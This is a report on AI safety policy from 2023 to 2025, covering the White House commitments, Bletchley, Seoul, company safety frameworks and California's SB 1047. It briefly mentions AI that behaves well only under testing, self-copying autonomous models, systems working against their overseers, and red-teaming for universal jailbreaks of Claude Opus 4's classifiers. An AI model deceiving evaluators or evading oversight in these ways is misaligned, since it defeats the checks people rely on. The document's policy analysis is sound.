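On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight commitments to specific actions, which the White House had obtained. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

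The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has three groups of commitments.

- Testing comes first, under the heading of safety. Companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They would look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, for hacking skills, for the ability to control physical equipment or make copies of itself, and for bias. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments.
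- For security, companies promised to protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies would limit access to staff who needed it and watch for threats from insiders. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, for example through bounties.
- Disclosure makes up much of the third group, which the White House called "trust". Companies promised to develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and to publish reports on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests. The same group contains promises to prioritise research on bias and privacy and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

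Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than anything already released, including GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on the frontier notable. The pause letter had used a similar threshold, but its signatories wanted companies to stop training models beyond GPT-4, while the White House let them continue as long as they tested the models before release. Because the testing and reporting promises largely excluded existing products, they mostly did not cover the harms that concerned Gebru and colleagues.

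The wording also gave companies a lot of freedom. They promised to "work toward" sharing information, to "invest in" security and to "prioritize" research, but set no amounts or deadlines. They could withhold the results of tests for dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception was sensible, but each company would decide for itself when it applied. Above all, the text did not specify which test results would count as a failure, or what a company should do after one. A developer could find that its model helped people make a weapon, report this in general terms and release the model without breaking a promise to test it.

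The Biden administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". Outsiders could check whether companies kept some of them, such as publishing reports on new models, but could see much less of the companies' internal security. This limited later attempts to score the companies.

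### What leading academics wanted instead

On 24 October 2023, a week before the British summit, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and other researchers published their own proposals as a preprint, before peer review. According to Carrier Management (2023), the preprint asked companies and governments to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, and to make developers legally liable for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Nearly all of its 25 authors worked at universities or non-profit institutes, although one also advised Google DeepMind and another joined that company after co-writing the paper.

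In that final version, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They wanted safety funding comparable to what companies spent on making models more capable. The money would pay for work on problems that more computing power alone would not solve, such as understanding how a model reaches its answers or detecting a system that behaves well only during testing.

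The other central argument from Bengio and colleagues was that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may display the ability in a slightly different setting or after further training. If regulators allow every model that has not failed a test, they are treating it as safe until someone proves otherwise. Bengio and colleagues wanted to reverse this by requiring developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks stay within limits set by the government. Aviation and medical-device companies already make such cases.

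The table compares the July 2023 promises with the 2024 text of the academics' proposals.

| Subject | White House commitments | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by company staff and outside experts before major releases | Law gives outside auditors on-site access from the start of development, including to the model's inner workings |
| Sharing information | Companies join a forum and work towards sharing news of dangers | Law requires incident reports, registration of frontier models and protection for whistleblowers; governments monitor supercomputer use |
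| Protecting models from theft | Restricted access to weights and a programme against insider threats | For exceptionally capable systems, security that can withstand hackers working for a state |
| Finding flaws after release | Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders | No bounty scheme; mandatory incident reports instead |
| Identifying AI-made content | Watermarks or data on where the content came from | No equivalent |
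| Reporting on models | Public reports on abilities, limitations and test results | Safety cases, which government experts and outside auditors assess |
| Safety research | A promise to prioritise research on societal risks, with no amount | At least one-third of AI research and development budgets |
| Beneficial uses | Support for work on problems such as climate change and cancer | No specific duty |
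| Response to a dangerous ability | None specified | Companies name their response in advance; governments can halt development or deployment |
| Penalty for failure | None | Legal liability for foreseeable, preventable harm and for safety claims that prove false |

The companies had promised watermarking and bug bounties, which the academics did not ask for. The largest differences are in the last two rows, where the White House list is empty. When *Science* published the paper, Russell told the University of Oxford (2024) that he and his co-authors wanted "strict regulation by governments" instead of voluntary codes that the industry had written for itself. He added that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies.

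But until laws were ready, Bengio and colleagues wanted the major companies to make voluntary "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures a company will take if it finds a particular dangerous ability in a model. Independent experts would examine these commitments, and regulators could turn the best into standards for everyone. Their proposed laws used the same approach. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed, so people who disagreed about the speed of progress could still support the same policy.

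One difficulty is who would judge a safety case. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test advanced models, which was partly why they placed the burden on developers. Yet a regulator needs much of the same expertise to notice what a developer has left out of its argument. Outside auditors could supply some of it if companies gave them the access the paper calls for. LeCun's objection also applies, because auditing a model from the start of development, or licensing that development, means regulating research. Bengio and colleagues tried to limit this effect by reserving the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and protecting low-risk academic work.

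### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told an audience in Washington that it was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", Axios reported.

About 150 people attended, including ministers, officials, academics, members of civil-society groups and senior figures from the main developers, among them Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk. Inviting China was controversial in Britain, but Aguirre had called a leading role for China "absolutely critical". Tegmark had asked for a summit with no "second-tier" participants, according to the Future of Life Institute.

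On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm if people misused them or lost control of them. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also agreed that the developers of these models had an especially strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. Company heads and academics had warned of extinction in a personal capacity in May, and governments had now acknowledged the possibility of catastrophe in an official document. Neither statement committed its signatories to any specific action.

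On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the companies. Developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI agreed that governments should have a role in testing their next models before and after release, especially for national security risks. China did not join this agreement. Britain turned an existing government team into an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests, and the United States announced its own institute.

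This went beyond the White House commitments of July, under which a company could choose its own outside testers. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had argued that governments should not leave companies to assess themselves. But he was in no hurry to legislate, so the new British institute needed developers' consent to examine an unreleased model and could not stop a release. OpenAI (2025) later listed what it had agreed at Bletchley among its "voluntary commitments". Before the summit, the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI (2023) responded with a paper that described its progress on the White House commitments and its plans for a framework on frontier risks.

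Critics thought the summit's guest list and agenda favoured the companies. Just before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that the event was closed, that it concentrated on remote dangers from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules, and that it left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, made a related point in London on the first day, arguing that an older patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

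The declaration mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but the firm arrangements were about frontier models. Officials had negotiated them with the companies that made those models, since only the developers could give a government access to a model before release. As a result, people with complaints about existing products had no comparable place in the talks that produced the testing agreement.

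Governments at the summit gave academics a larger role in assessing the evidence by commissioning a report on the science of advanced AI's risks. They asked Bengio to lead it, with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. The report was to summarise what researchers knew without recommending policy, so it left out Bengio's own proposals for licensing and liability. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. Bengio's team covered bias, privacy and the effects on jobs as well as loss of control, a wider range of harms than the summit's organisers had focused on.

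## 2023 to 2024: company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first company safety framework on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that each would have a safety framework. The frameworks resembled the "if-then" commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted.

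The idea came partly from Paul Christiano and the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, who had been developing it outside the companies. METR advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### How a safety framework works

Frameworks differ in detail, but the typical one has six steps.

1. The company names a severe harm. Anthropic (2023) chose catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
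2. It works out what a model would have to be able to do to bring about that harm, and sets a capability threshold there. One of Anthropic's first thresholds was a model that would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already made possible.
3. It tests its models as they grow, using tests that should give a warning before a model reaches the threshold.
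4. It applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make a model harder to steal, and deployment measures, such as filters that block certain answers, make it harder to misuse.
5. It decides whether to release the model or train it further. If the safeguards are not ready, the company should wait.
6. It reports the results to its board and, where it thinks publication is safe, to the public.

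The tests need a safety margin because a company runs them only at intervals, and a model could become dangerous in between. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. A model that just avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and would still need 50% more effective compute to reach the threshold. This assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with effective compute, because a sudden jump could use up the whole margin between two tests.

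A test can also miss an ability that the model already has. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model might do badly on a test about weapons only because it refused to answer. Anthropic therefore counted an ability as present if someone could bring it out with further work costing less than 1% of what the original training cost. The company acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do. This problem led Bengio and colleagues to ask for safety cases.

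### The first three frameworks

Anthropic based its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet add much risk. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

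OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades each of four kinds of risk from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has seven "critical capability levels" in four fields.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse; models that act and copy themselves on their own | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; faster AI research |
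| Example of a threshold | A model succeeds at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself | A model enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a weapon ("high" risk) | A model could, for example, triple the pace of progress in AI methods at a leading laboratory |
| When the company tests | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough in methods | Aims to test after every sixfold increase, and every three months of further training |
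| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy; one staff member oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
| What would stop a release | Expert testers can still get help with a catastrophe | Risk is above "medium" after safeguards | Deployment safeguards are not ready |
| What would stop development | Security for the next safety level is not ready | Risk is above "high" after safeguards | Security is not ready, although the company may add other measures instead of stopping |

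Anthropic made the firmest promise to stop. It would pause training whenever its security fell behind its models' abilities, and it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI could continue to develop a model graded "high" and release it once safeguards lowered the grade to "medium". Google DeepMind would pause development or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so its framework did not strictly require a halt.

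Anthropic also addressed the problem of slowing down when its rivals did not. It would ignore the help people could already get from rivals' models when measuring how much danger its own model added. Otherwise, each company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the previous one. But Anthropic kept an exception for emergencies. For example, if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments.

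At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company would assess the evidence and recommend a response. The company's leaders appointed the group's members and could make decisions without it. So the person running the business would normally also decide whether a model was too dangerous to sell, unless the board intervened. Anthropic's compliance officer had to report any shortcomings to the board every quarter.

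### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect eight days before the model's release.

The decision depended on a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain or make these weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were enough. But it had improved on some tasks that Anthropic used as stand-ins for work on biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model, even if it did not yet know whether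 that model needed them.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and experts who probed it found more cause for concern. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. None of this proved that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still studying whether it had when it released the model. The company explained that such judgements take longer as models get closer to a threshold.

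Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company must apply the higher standard, even without proof that a model needs it, unless it has established that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had not established this for Claude Opus 4, though it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. It reserved the right to remove the new safeguards if further study showed that the model did not need them.

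The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and Claude's replies in real time and block help with weapons. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past a model's defences, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps and an attacker would need repeated answers over a long period. A single fact, such as the formula for a nerve agent, would be of little use. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. This and other testing found a few that might work, and Anthropic reported that it had found ways to fix them. Organisations with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology could apply for exemptions.

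Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The weights are so large that copying them at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft.

Anthropic's rule partly shifted the burden of proof as Bengio and colleagues had recommended, since uncertainty about the model led to stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had written the rule itself, and it also judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The case also did not test Anthropic's promise to wait, because the safeguards were ready in time. Some observers already doubted that Anthropic would keep its commitments, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused it of retreating from earlier promises.

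### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

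The official text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the promises under three outcomes.

- Companies manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. It assesses risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
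- Companies are accountable for developing and releasing models safely. They assign people and resources to carry out the promises, and keep reviewing their internal rules.
- Companies are open with outsiders about their approach. They publish how they are carrying out the promises, except where this would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They also explain how academics, governments and the public take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

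The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. This promise filled the main gap in the 2023 White House commitments, most of which the Seoul text repeated.

Each company would still choose its own thresholds and judge whether its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. A company that set a very high threshold might never have to stop. Companies were supposed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". They also had to define thresholds so that someone could assess whether a model had breached them, which should have ruled out the vaguest wording.

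The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union also announced that they intended to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

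In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, several academics praised the companies' promises. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who thought the public and governments could see too little of the risks, called the promises a significant step towards effective regulation. Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe, but added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

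Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported in late April that three of four major developers had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley.

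### What the published frameworks have in common

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows which of nine elements each framework contains.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 | None |
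| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

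All twelve companies have a plan for changing their policy, but four set no conditions for halting development, although all four promised in the Seoul commitments to halt it in extreme cases. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague sentence about oversight could count the same as a detailed procedure.

The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere's framework instead concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are closer to the concerns of Gebru and colleagues about products already in use. Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment, meaning systems that work against the people in charge of them, to its framework, while OpenAI no longer lists persuasion.

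Thresholds that sound alike can also measure different things, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could stay below its threshold if a rival's product already offered the same help. Anthropic had expressly excluded that reasoning in 2023.

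### Criticism and the developers' replies

Much of the criticism is that companies set their own thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, a commentary published in Tech Policy Press after the release of Claude Opus 4, argued that governments, academics and civil society should determine and oversee them.

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

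Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Engineers in other dangerous industries express this limit as a probability and a severity, for instance a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a given number of people. AI companies mostly use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly noted that companies' limits are often implicit in how they respond to a test, such as by restricting access. Without a stated limit, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has decided to accept more risk than before.

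Capability thresholds are a practical substitute for risk thresholds, since a developer can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work but cannot readily measure the chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic. Companies could still state the risk they are willing to accept and use it to set their capability thresholds. Outsiders could then at least dispute the reasoning.

Stelling and colleagues also found little independent oversight. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention a senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Early commitments to external checks were also weak. In 2023, OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but it would decide how often to hold them and doubted that qualified auditors would be available. Google DeepMind promised only to explore how to involve third parties. Yet in the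 expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective.

Developers mainly replied that the science was too young for precise limits. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative". Aleksander Madry, then its head of preparedness, said "We really need to have science", according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the research behind Google DeepMind's policy as "nascent". They also warned that strong safeguards could slow innovation and limit access to useful technology, so companies had to weigh the benefits against the risks.

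Experts outside the companies share some of this uncertainty. Respondents to the Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) largely disagreed about what a company should do after a model breaches a threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field. They assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

Immature science explains the missing numbers better than it explains the weak oversight. Companies can set up an audit committee or appoint a risk officer without a breakthrough in AI research. Other industries have used them for decades, and some AI companies have them too. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best rival's practice on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was only 20%.

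Developers also argue that they must be able to revise the rules. Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody has yet built the AI systems that the policy's highest levels will cover, whereas biosafety officials know the germs they regulate. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the Seoul text for letting companies refine their approaches as the science develops.

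A fixed rule could become useless if, for example, researchers discovered that a test measured the wrong ability, but a company that is free to change its rules can also raise a threshold just as its next model approaches it. Anthropic tried to limit this in 2023 by requiring its board to approve each change and publishing the change before it took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had since weakened their promises without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a record of every change and the reasons for it, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

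## 2024 to 2025: developers and academics take sides on binding law

In the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which had studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Over the next year and a half, employees, academics and companies argued about whether law should replace voluntary commitments, mainly in California, New York and Brussels.

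### The "Right to Warn" letter

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) cites a Vox report that OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in spring 2024, told The Markup that safety procedures were breached in 2022 when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval.

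On 4 June, 13 people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Hilton and colleagues asked companies to stop using contracts or money to suppress criticism about risks. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture that also let them raise concerns publicly as long as they didn't reveal trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

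They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who saw a company ignore its own safety framework might therefore have nothing illegal to report. A law that made such frameworks compulsory would also give employees a legal violation to report.

### What SB 1047 would have required

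Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced such a law in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The smallest facility that the bill counted as a computing cluster could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and would need almost 12 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶. A company that adapted a covered model also had a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

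The bill concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

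- Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. It had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
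- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and let employees report dangers without retaliation.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

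*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explained that a developer would have to pay for a catastrophe only if it had failed to take reasonable care, so it would not be automatically liable when someone misused its model. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill would thus give legal weight to documents that companies had been writing voluntarily.

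### Academics for and against the bill

In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They thought voluntary promises were not enough because developers had too strong an incentive to cut corners. They added that without a law, a careful company is at a disadvantage against a careless one, which is the problem a company faces if it slows down alone.

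Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, thought the bill would hurt the people with the fewest resources. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), she argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, so liability would make them defensive. She also objected to the shutdown requirement because programmers would hesitate to build on an open model, which anyone can download, if its developer might switch it off. University researchers and students, she said, depend on such models.

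In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their control. The final text supports him, since a copy on a student's computer would not be under the developer's control. Li's wider worry about open models is harder to dismiss. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and Russell and colleagues accepted that liability might discourage some releases, though they considered this desirable when the danger was real.

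Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Wiener replied in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that other California bills dealt with those and "You can’t do everything in one bill".

Andrew Ng wrote in Time that legislators should regulate applications, such as a medical device or a political deepfake, because the maker of a general-purpose technology cannot control what others do with it. This works well when a hospital or a bank offers the public a product built on the model and can be held responsible for it, but less well when a terrorist uses a model directly. Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" would be in that case, and argued that the developer should share responsibility because it could have prevented the harm.

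Yann LeCun's main concern was open models. He warned that without them there would be "no academic research on large models" and AI start-ups would die, according to The Nation (2024). Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

Several academics had ties to the parties. LeCun worked for Meta, and Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). On the other side, Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. These ties do not show whether the academics' arguments were right, but they make it hard to treat the dispute as independent scholars against industry.

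### The companies' objections and Anthropic's amendments

OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted federal rules. In its letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024), the company argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state officials enforcing the bill, but the company had not explained which safety duty was unreasonable.

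OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. It said one backed the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources and the third funded AI education. None of those aims would require OpenAI to test a model or pay for a disaster.

Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yet both companies had promised in Seoul to assess their models and stop if the risk became intolerable. If nobody knew how to judge a risk, that promise also meant little. The bill would have changed who benefits from the ambiguity, because courts would have interpreted the requirements instead of the companies themselves.

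Anthropic changed its position more than any other developer. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was too early for such legislation and that an industry consensus should form first, Goldman reported. In July, the company offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In its letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee (2024), Anthropic argued that the science was too young for officials to dictate safety measures. It said companies should publish a safety plan and be honest about it, and that if a catastrophe occurred, a court should ask whether a weak plan had contributed.

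Legislators accepted some of these requests in August.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No new state agency for frontier models | No Frontier Model Division, but a new Board of Frontier Models, and another agency took over some of the division's powers |
| Enforcement before any harm only for dishonesty, a missing plan or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower penalties, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
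| The quality of a safety plan counts when a court judges reasonable care | Adopted |
| No mention of perjury | Adopted |
| No identity checks on customers of cloud-computing companies | Checks stayed |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| No whistleblower duties concerning contractors | Contractors stayed |

Anthropic's preferred approach would let companies improve their methods without waiting for a regulator. But a court can punish a company only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Gary Marcus still wanted the governor to sign the bill, but he thought the August changes had badly weakened it. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he regretted that developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

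On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also supported the bill, though he described the decision as "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024).

Some employees disagreed with their own companies. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former staff of leading developers urged the governor to sign the bill, VentureBeat reported. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms, as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). LeCun responded that many supporters were naive about the difficulty of the next steps in AI and overestimated their employers' lead.

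### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought it should have considered whether a system involved critical decisions or sensitive data, instead of applying strict standards to every function of a large model.

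Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to propose a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which had been in the bill he vetoed.

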